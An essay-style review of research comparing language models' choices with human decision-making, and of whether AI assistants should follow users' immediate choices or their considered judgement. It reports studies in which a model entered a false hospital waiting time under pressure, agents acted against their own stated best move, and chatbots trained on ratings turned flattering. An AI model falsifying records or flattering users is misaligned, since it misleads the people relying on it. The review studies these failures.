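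Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power improve their beliefs. The first suggestion is hard to reconcile with the finding that post-training makes models less human-like overall, and they didn't compare models before and after that stage. Another possible explanation is that the models' training data included descriptions of the experiments. Textbooks report what most people prefer in problems like the $1,000 one, but for problems about probability they also give the right answer. A model that had learned these answers from textbooks would produce the same pattern.

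Models' choices between sooner and later rewards look less human. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people. People's discount rate, *k* in the hyperbolic formula, was about 0.013 per day, which makes $100 in 30 days worth about $72 now. At 0.004, a rate typical of the models, it is worth about $89.

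This patience was unstable. Reasoning step by step increased present bias in a model with 4 billion parameters but reduced it in one with 8 billion. In another test, the 4-billion-parameter model chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. The money was needed for a purpose with a deadline between one and five years away, so the larger sum would arrive too late. The model still picked it about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. Present bias can't explain that error, since it would favour the earlier payment. Leading commercial models answered correctly at least 95% of the time.

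### The same choice for different reasons

Even when a model chooses as people do, it may not weigh the options as they do. Suppose someone values a jar of jam at

α_Q × quality − α_P × price,

where α_Q and α_P are the weights they give to quality and price. A fancy jar scores 30 points more for quality than a plain one and costs $4 more. If α_Q is 0.1 and α_P is 1, the extra quality is worth 3 and the extra cost counts for 4, so they buy the plain jar. According to a theory by Pedro Bordalo and colleagues, people in an organic farm shop think of jam as a treat, and so give more weight to quality and less to price. If α_Q rises to 0.12 and α_P falls to 0.8, the extra quality is worth 3.6 and the extra cost counts for 3.2, so they buy the fancy jar.

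The farm shop could also make every fancy product 2 points more attractive without changing the weight on price or quality. The customer would still buy the fancy jar, but each extra dollar on its price would put them off as much as before. To distinguish this effect from a change in weights, *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) varied the setting, price and quality across 140,000 product choices.

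All twelve models in the study chose the premium product more often when the setting suggested a treat than when it suggested a routine purchase. On average, they chose it more than twice as often. The researchers could measure the weights in ten of the models. Both weights changed as the theory predicts for people in only 26% of the combinations of model and setting. In 62% only one weight changed in the predicted direction, and in 12% neither did.

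Sun and colleagues compared the models with a theory and earlier studies, not with people answering the same questions, so part of the mismatch could come from errors in the theory. Even so, a shop shouldn't rely on such a model to set prices, because the model might correctly predict that the farm shop will sell more fancy jam and still get the effect of a price rise wrong.

More computing power didn't reliably make these models less sensitive to context. The largest of three Gemma models from Google was about three times as sensitive as the smallest, and step-by-step reasoning made two of the four Qwen models in one test more sensitive. Economists often explain people's sensitivity to context by their limited attention. If a similar limit explained the models' sensitivity, more computing power ought to reduce it, so bounded rationality doesn't seem to explain the models' behaviour as well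 as it explains people's.

### The knowing–doing gap

Some AI agents work out or state the right action and then take a different one, which researchers call the knowing–doing gap. This seems very similar to how people sometimes fail to choose what they know is best.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Gemma 2 a set of buttons with unknown average payoffs and 50 presses to earn as much as it could. A good player has to try enough buttons to find the best one without wasting too many presses on bad ones. One standard method scores each button by adding its average payoff so far to a bonus that is larger for buttons pressed less often. The player always presses the button with the highest score, so untried buttons come first.

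The researchers told the 27-billion-parameter version to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, however, it pressed that button only about a fifth of the time, and more than half the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. Training smaller versions with rewards for higher payoffs made them explore more, but still not enough. Trying every button once at the start was simpler and brought the largest version close to the ideal.

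In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a small maze with a key and a locked door. They trained simple programs to read the language model's position from its internal activity, and used the noisy-rational model to infer from its moves how much it valued each square. They measured the gap as the value the language model loses by not making the best move, given what it seems to believe. If going left is worth 0.9 and the model goes up, which is worth 0.4, the gap is 0.5. The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first.

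Those averages are not very reliable. The inferred values correctly predicted 29% of the immediate moves, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions, so much of the gap may be due to error in the values. They predicted 45% of the moves made after reasoning, which is better but still not good. In three individual cases, which are easier to interpret, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction but moved that way anyway.

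*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) looked for the same gap in moral choices. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office. Emergency patients have waited 38 minutes on average, but the hospital gets a bonus if the average is below 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. OLMo-3, a small open model, consistently chose to report 38 minutes when asked what Dana should do, but entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts when asked to act as Dana.

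Reblitz-Richardson then looked at 136 scenarios in which OLMo-3 gave a stable verdict about what was right but took the wrong action fairly often. The model typically acted against its own verdict about one time in five under pressures such as the bonus and the threat to jobs, and about one time in ten without them. Choosing scenarios this way inflates both rates. The model also reasoned before giving its verdict but had to act immediately, which probably explains why it sometimes acted against its verdict even without pressure.

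A fairer comparison covered nearly 600 scenarios and made the model give both its verdict and its action immediately. Pressure still moved the action further from the verdict, but only by about 2 percentage points for OLMo-3 and 3 for Meta's version of Llama 3.1. Three other small models showed no detectable gap. One of them, Tulu 3, was built from the same pretrained model as Meta's version, so the difference must come from post-training.

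Reasoning about the stakes before acting narrowed the gap in both models that had one. But the reasoning seems to have encouraged following the written rule more than protecting the people the rule was meant for. It moved OLMo-3 towards following the rule even in scenarios where doing so would harm somebody.

### Is this akrasia?

It is hard to show that a language model acts against its own better judgement. OLMo-3 gave its verdict on Dana in one conversation and acted as Dana in another, without access to the first, so it may not have held that verdict while it was acting. Its two answers may be more like those of the patients who chose different cancer treatments depending on whether the same figures were given as death rates or survival rates.

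Gemma 2 did its calculation and pressed the button within a single answer, so its case avoids that problem. But calculating that a button has the highest score isn't clearly the same as judging that pressing it would be best. The model may have produced the numbers much as Aristotle's drunk man recites Empedocles. Hare's explanation of people who say "ought" without meaning it also seems more plausible for a language model than for Ruth, because a model trained on human writing can easily report what most people would say it ought to do.

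Ruth also wants something that conflicts with her judgement. It is hard to see what competing want would make Gemma 2 press a familiar button, and its failure looks more like forgetting an intention formed a few seconds earlier. The Dana scenarios are more plausibly akrasia, because the gap shrinks when the temptation goes away.

The reasoning that gpt-oss-20b writes influences what it does. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning from a different decision, its move followed that reasoning. But they also found that its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning, usually long before a decision appeared in the text. Some of the later reasoning may therefore resemble the explanations of people who had matched the cards in Wason's puzzle and then justified their choices with logic.

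A better test would ask the model for its verdict, have it act in the same conversation, and then ask for the verdict again. Earlier in the conversation, the model could also have the chance to lock the waiting-time record against false entries, though doing so would set back its task somewhat. If it locked the record when it could, entered 29 minutes when it couldn't, and gave the same verdict throughout, its behaviour would be much closer to Ruth's when she hands over her phone.

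Closing the gap doesn't always make an agent better. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) considers an agent that believes something while also believing that it has no justification for doing so. Suppose a checker objects to 1,000 of the agent's conclusions and is right about 900 of them. The agent has an internal signal that it can't consult when it judges its own reasoning, and this signal is present for 95 of the 100 sound conclusions and 45 of the 900 unsound ones. If the agent gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each unsound one, dropping everything scores 0 and keeping everything scores −800. Keeping only the conclusions with the signal scores 95 − 45 = 50, even though the agent may judge many of them unjustified.

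Agolli accepts that nobody has shown that a current system works this way. But the example, like Emily's decision to quit chemistry, illustrates that the part of an agent that disagrees with its judgement may be better informed. A developer who rewards an agent just for agreeing with itself may also end up with one that approves of whatever it does.

### Should an agent choose as people do?

People might find an agent that chooses as they do easier to predict and talk to. They often predict what others will do by imagining themselves in the same position, and an assistant whose choices make no sense to them is difficult to instruct or correct. Binz and colleagues suggest using human-like models to simulate patients to train psychiatrists, students to improve lessons, and the public to forecast responses to a policy. These simulations need to include human mistakes, since a simulated student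 who never misunderstands fractions would not help a teacher improve a lesson on them.

An assistant that manages someone's savings is different because it makes real decisions for them. If it chooses as people do, it will copy their errors. With a β of 0.75, it might keep putting off a pension payment for a user who installed it because they kept putting the payment off themselves. A popular assistant could make the same mistake for millions of people at once.

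A human-like agent might not be easier to predict. Liu and colleagues note that people expect others to be more rational than they really are, so an agent that always took the better gamble might surprise them less than one with human inconsistencies. An agent that only partly resembles people could be the most misleading. Someone who saw it buy fancy jam in the farm shop would probably assume that it cared less about prices there, which would be wrong for many of the models that Sun and colleagues tested.

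An agent can also predict human mistakes without making them. A good assistant for Ruth would predict that she will pick up her phone at seven, but it wouldn't put off the work she had given it. Post-training currently makes it harder for one model to do both, but a developer could use one model to predict what people will do and another to choose.

An experiment could test whether the benefits of an assistant that chooses as people do outweigh the mistakes it copies from them. Researchers could randomly assign people either an assistant trained to choose this way or one trained to serve the user's stated goals as well as possible. Both should talk in the same way, because an agent can sound human without choosing as people do. Users would predict each decision before seeing it, then check it for mistakes, including some the researchers had planted. If users predicted the human-like assistant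 better and caught enough extra mistakes to make up for those it copied, there would be a good case for building it. If they understood the other assistant just as well, copying human mistakes would do harm without any benefit.

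## Should AI serve people's choices or their considered judgement?

An assistant that can predict when Ruth will pick up her phone still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose she has another report due, and at noon she asks her assistant to keep her off her phone until morning. At midnight she asks it to let her back on. The assistant could follow her latest choice. It could follow her considered judgement, meaning what she would endorse after informed reflection, away from the temptation of the moment. It could simply help her keep her own plan, or it could do whatever a good assistant ought to do in that situation.

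### The case for each answer

An assistant that follows Ruth's latest choice unlocks the phone. At midnight she may know things that it doesn't, such as that the report is finished or that her sister is in hospital. If it does what she asks, it also can't impose anybody else's idea of a good life on her, and its makers can't pass off their own interests as hers.

The case for considered judgement is that people often regret what they ask for. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that an assistant built to satisfy people's stated wants as fully as possible will reinforce momentary impulses, including ones they would later reject. If Ruth thinks at midnight that she should leave the phone alone, unlocking it is a problem by her own standard.

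Helping Ruth keep her plan is less ambitious. The assistant has to remember what she asked for and make that harder to abandon, as other commitment devices do, but it doesn't have to work out what is good for her. The rickshaw drivers in Chennai gave up money for that kind of help.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that one person's preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. Preferences change, some are unacceptable, and some don't exist yet, as when a person hasn't decided which of two careers would be better. An assistant built to maximise a score might steer that person towards one anyway. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather design assistants around the norms of their role, including the ideal of a good assistant.

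One such role is the fiduciary, who must put a client's interests first, as a trustee does. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) discusses a user who asks for tips on the best vape. An overbearing fiduciary would refuse to help because vaping is unhealthy. The paper favours an adviser who offers guidance and leaves the decision to the user.

### How a platform can gain time while its users lose out

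A party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps may refill it, assuming the guest wants more, but the guest may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model of social media in which the platform wants to make its users happy but can see only how long they stay.

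Each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self, and looks at one post after another.

1. While the reflective self is interested, each post is worth *v* on average. Spending the same time elsewhere would be worth *W*.
2. After each post, the reflective self wants another with probability *q*. On average it wants 1/(1 − *q*) posts.
3. Each post appeals to the impulsive self with probability *p*. When that happens, the user goes straight on to the next post without considering whether to leave.
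4. Once the reflective self has had enough, the user therefore looks at another *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average. These are worth nothing, and each one uses up time worth *W*.

The average visit lasts 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*) posts. The reflective self values the visit at (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*). The table shows what happens as the platform makes its posts harder to resist, with *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.5.

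| Chance that a post hooks the impulsive self (*p*) | Posts per visit | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0, because the user quits | 0 |

Visits get longer and less valuable until users suddenly leave for good. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if the platform can change only *p*, the setting that keeps users longest always leaves them with a value of 0.

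Longer visits can also be a good sign. Suppose the platform starts from the first row and improves its posts so that *q* rises to 0.75. Visits double to 4 posts and their value doubles to 8. If it instead raises *p* to two thirds, visits also double to 4 posts, but their value halves to 2. A company that measures only time can't tell these changes apart, but it could if it also asked people how many posts they had meant to view. They would answer 4 in the first case and 2 in the second.

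Eliminating unwanted time isn't the right goal either, since people who never visit have none. Posts that are harder to resist may also be more valuable, in which case a little unwanted time can be worth it.

The model assumes that the reflective self is right, which economists who dispute the long-run view of welfare would not accept. It also assumes that users know what a visit will be worth before they open the app, though a naive user might not. If *p* is 0.9, each visit lasts 11 posts and leaves the user 5 worse off, but someone who believes that *p* is 0.5 expects to gain 3 and keeps coming back. The platform then never sees the sudden departures that might have warned it.

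### What people click and what they say they want

Twitter's own tests showed that people spent more time on the site when it ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and retweets, than when it showed the newest first. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, checked whether people also preferred what the ranking showed them. In February 2023 they collected the ranking's top ten tweets for each of 806 American users, along with the ten newest from accounts the user followed. Each user then saw their twenty tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

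Overall, users liked the engagement-ranked tweets very slightly more (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked the political ones less (by 0.18). The engagement-ranked tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or own side (by 0.24).

Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets that user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. People who say what they want may therefore get a more pleasant feed that challenges them less. But the users had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, and nobody used the third feed.

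Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, ran an experiment in which people did respond to the recommendations. They trained one system to predict which news article a person would actually want to read, and another to predict which one they would ideally want to read. The first was more likely to suggest a paternity scandal, and the second personal finance tips. They tested both on 6,488 people and compared results for the 2,504 whose two recommendations differed.

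| Outcome | Article people actually wanted | Article people ideally wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |

People would also pay about a fifth more for the service that recommended what they ideally wanted. This is good evidence that people's clicks differ from their considered judgement and that a system can learn both, but weaker evidence that people were better off. They answered straight after reading one article, and nobody checked whether those who read about pensions went on to save more. Someone who has just read about pensions may feel better off only because they think they ought to read about them.

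Some choices reflect people's values much better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their values, then measured the values expressed by posts in their feeds. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but the values that the ranking promoted tended to conflict slightly with their own (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the promoted values slightly matched Republicans' own.

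Replies may be part of the reason. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies did so less, perhaps because people reply to posts that annoy them. X's ranking can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues had only 961 likes, reposts and replies, so this explanation needs a proper test. Still, a platform that wants to act on people's choices has to decide which ones to use, and people probably choose whom to follow more calmly than they answer an insult.

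Platforms also have a financial reason to prefer clicks. *Bonsai* (2025) reports that when Meta tested feeds closer to chronological order in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

### Guiding someone through their tasks

An assistant that helps people keep their plans has to work out which obstacles to remove. In a 2014 model by Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren, a project is a network of tasks with several routes to the end. At each point, a person with present bias compares the remaining routes, counting the effort of the next task in full and multiplying the effort of later tasks by β. They take the first step of whichever route seems easiest, then compare again. If the effort of even the easiest route seems greater than β times the final reward, they give up.

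Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, study how a helper can guide a present-biased person by removing or adding links between tasks. In their example, an engineer called Bob has a β of 0.5, so the reward of 36 he will get for finishing a piece of software feels like 18 while he works. His team leader, Alice, wants him to do a full evaluation, which only the thorough route includes.

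| Route | Effort for each task | How much it seems to take at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 10, 10, 10 | 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 |
| Simplified | 10, 8, 8 | 10 + 0.5 × 16 = 18 |
| Shortcut | 10, 2, 10 | 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 16 |

Left alone, Bob takes the shortcut. If Alice removes it, he chooses the simplified route, because the thorough one still seems to take more effort than the reward is worth. So she also adds a step that takes 1 unit of effort and leads from the end of the first simplified task to the second thorough one. When Bob gets there, finishing the simplified route seems to take 12 units of effort (8 + 0.5 × 8) and switching seems to take 11 (1 + 0.5 × 20), so he switches and does the evaluation.

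Alice has got Bob to do something he would have refused if he had seen all the work involved. At the start, the route he ends up on would have seemed to take 10 + 0.5 × 21 = 20.5 units of effort, so he would have given up if it had been the only one. It actually takes 31 units, compared with 22 for the shortcut. Alice may be right that the software needs a full evaluation, but she has used Bob's present bias for her own purposes. An assistant could use the same method for Ruth's purposes, by locking the phone away and suggesting that she just open the report and fix one sentence.

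The method requires the assistant to know Bob's β very accurately. If β is even slightly below 0.5, he gives up at the start, and if it is above about 0.58, he stays on the simplified route. An assistant is unlikely to know anyone's β that precisely, because it is hard to infer from behaviour.

Even with perfect information, the helper may not be able to find the best plan. Belova and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set of changes is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This is true even for networks almost as simple as a branching tree. They also found a method that works well when the network is simple and its routes have only a few different total costs. An assistant could probably plan Ruth's evening this way if it rounded every task to the nearest half-hour, but it might not be able to plan her company's year.

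### Chatbots and immediate ratings

Developers train chatbots largely on people's ratings of single answers, which is close to following their choices. Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that this neglects people's long-term welfare. A chatbot may get a high rating right after it does a student's homework or takes a user's side in a quarrel, but that rating can't account for the skill the student doesn't learn or the friendship the user doesn't repair.

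Denton and colleagues gather research on how chatbots affect people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of self. A year-long study of cancer specialists found that AI made them more productive at first but gradually eroded their expertise. Other researchers found that people who got flattering answers about a conflict felt less responsible for it and were less willing to make up with the other person.

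The paper has no new data, and most of this research can't show that training on immediate ratings caused the harm. Specialists might lose their skills by relying on any tool that does the work well, however its developers trained it. Denton and colleagues accept that current training isn't the only cause and that long-term effects are hard to trace to particular model behaviours. They also report benefits, such as less loneliness among some people who use AI companions.

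The argument is strongest for flattery, because the mechanism is clear. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, training on their ratings will produce more agreement. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that OpenAI has had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering. They also cite a study in which people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice but their well-being didn't improve. This is evidence against the advice being useful, but it doesn't show that the advice was harmful.

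Developers could test this directly by training two copies of the same chatbot, one on users' immediate ratings and the other on ratings given a month later, then comparing how their users get on. The later ratings would be harder to learn from because, after a month of conversations and other events, users and developers may not know which answers helped.

Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer, alongside ordinary chatbots, at least one optional mode that aims at long-term well-being. In this mode, users would choose whether the chatbot carries out their requests, thinks with them or challenges them like a coach. The chatbot would have to give reasons for disagreeing, and users could overrule it.

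### Who decides what is good for someone?

Letting users choose the mode answers part of the paternalism objection, that a system should not override adults for their own good. The objection is more serious when somebody else chooses the goal. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. Their five ranking methods mostly favoured posts that might reduce hostility between the parties. The 9,386 participants included a control group with ordinary feeds.

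The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being didn't change. A small drop in hostility may well be good for the country, but the researchers chose that goal, so the result doesn't show that the new feeds served the users' own considered judgement. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises the question of who has the standing to define a good life, and lists individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates.

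A system can also satisfy people's preferences by changing them. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people form many of their preferences while using the systems meant to serve them. A company whose feed gets Ruth used to short videos can later report, correctly, that it shows her what she likes. Considered judgement is also vulnerable, since an assistant that discusses Ruth's goals with her every Sunday may gradually change them.

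Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how this could happen without anyone intending it. If developers reward an assistant for completing whatever instructions it gets, it has an incentive to steer users towards instructions that are easy to complete. They propose an assistant that has no preference about which instructions it gets, but they say it is unclear how to build one at scale.

Kanwal and Tran accept that every design influences people, and want that influence to be something people endorse on reflection. But the same system may have shaped their reflection. Asking people whether they endorse its influence after a few weeks without the system would be a better check, though an imperfect one.

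People can also reach the wrong conclusion on reflection when no one has interfered. Emily repeatedly and sincerely concluded that she should finish her doctorate, and an assistant that held her to that judgement would have kept her miserable for longer. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes that someone choosing a direction in life may still be learning what that future would mean and whether it is worth pursuing.

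### What to do at midnight

If the assistant always follows Ruth's latest choice, it unlocks the phone as soon as she asks. That is right if her sister is in hospital, but it defeats the purpose of her noon request, which was to give her some protection from her later choices.

An assistant that follows her considered judgement should sometimes unlock the phone. Suppose that on eight such nights out of ten she only wants to scroll, and unlocking the phone leaves her 4 worse off each time. On the other two she has a good reason, and keeping it locked leaves her 30 worse off each time. If the assistant can't tell these nights apart, unlocking loses 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 per night on average and refusing loses 0.2 × 30 = 6, so it should unlock the phone, even though she will usually regret it. If calls and messages from her family still get through when the phone is locked, refusing might lose only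 5 on each of those two nights, or 1 per night on average, so the assistant should refuse.

An assistant needs a record of Ruth's plan to help her keep it. At noon it could ask her what to do if she changes her mind, and she might tell it to refuse, to ask for a reason or to make her wait. She would then have agreed in advance to what it does at midnight, which makes the charge of paternalism much weaker. But she may have agreed carelessly, like the gym members who accepted contracts to exercise less, so she still needs a way to cancel the agreement.

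The norms of the role help determine what that way out should be. A human assistant who had agreed to look after Ruth's phone would probably remind her of the report and ask what had changed. If she insisted, he would give it back, because it is her phone. But a reminder alone may not do much. *Compass* (2026) tested prompts that ask people to reflect while they scroll. People who got the prompts rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent than a comparison group did, but neither difference was statistically significant.

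A delay would probably help more, because it takes away the immediate reward. Ten minutes may be too short, since the evidence that waiting weakens present bias comes from delays of a few hours. But a longer wait does more harm if Ruth has a good reason for wanting the phone that the assistant doesn't recognise. It would be best to ask Ruth at noon how long the wait should be. The assistant should let calls through all night, remind her at midnight of what she said and start the wait she agreed to. If she still wants the phone afterwards, the assistant should unlock it, even if it predicts that she will be sorry in the morning.
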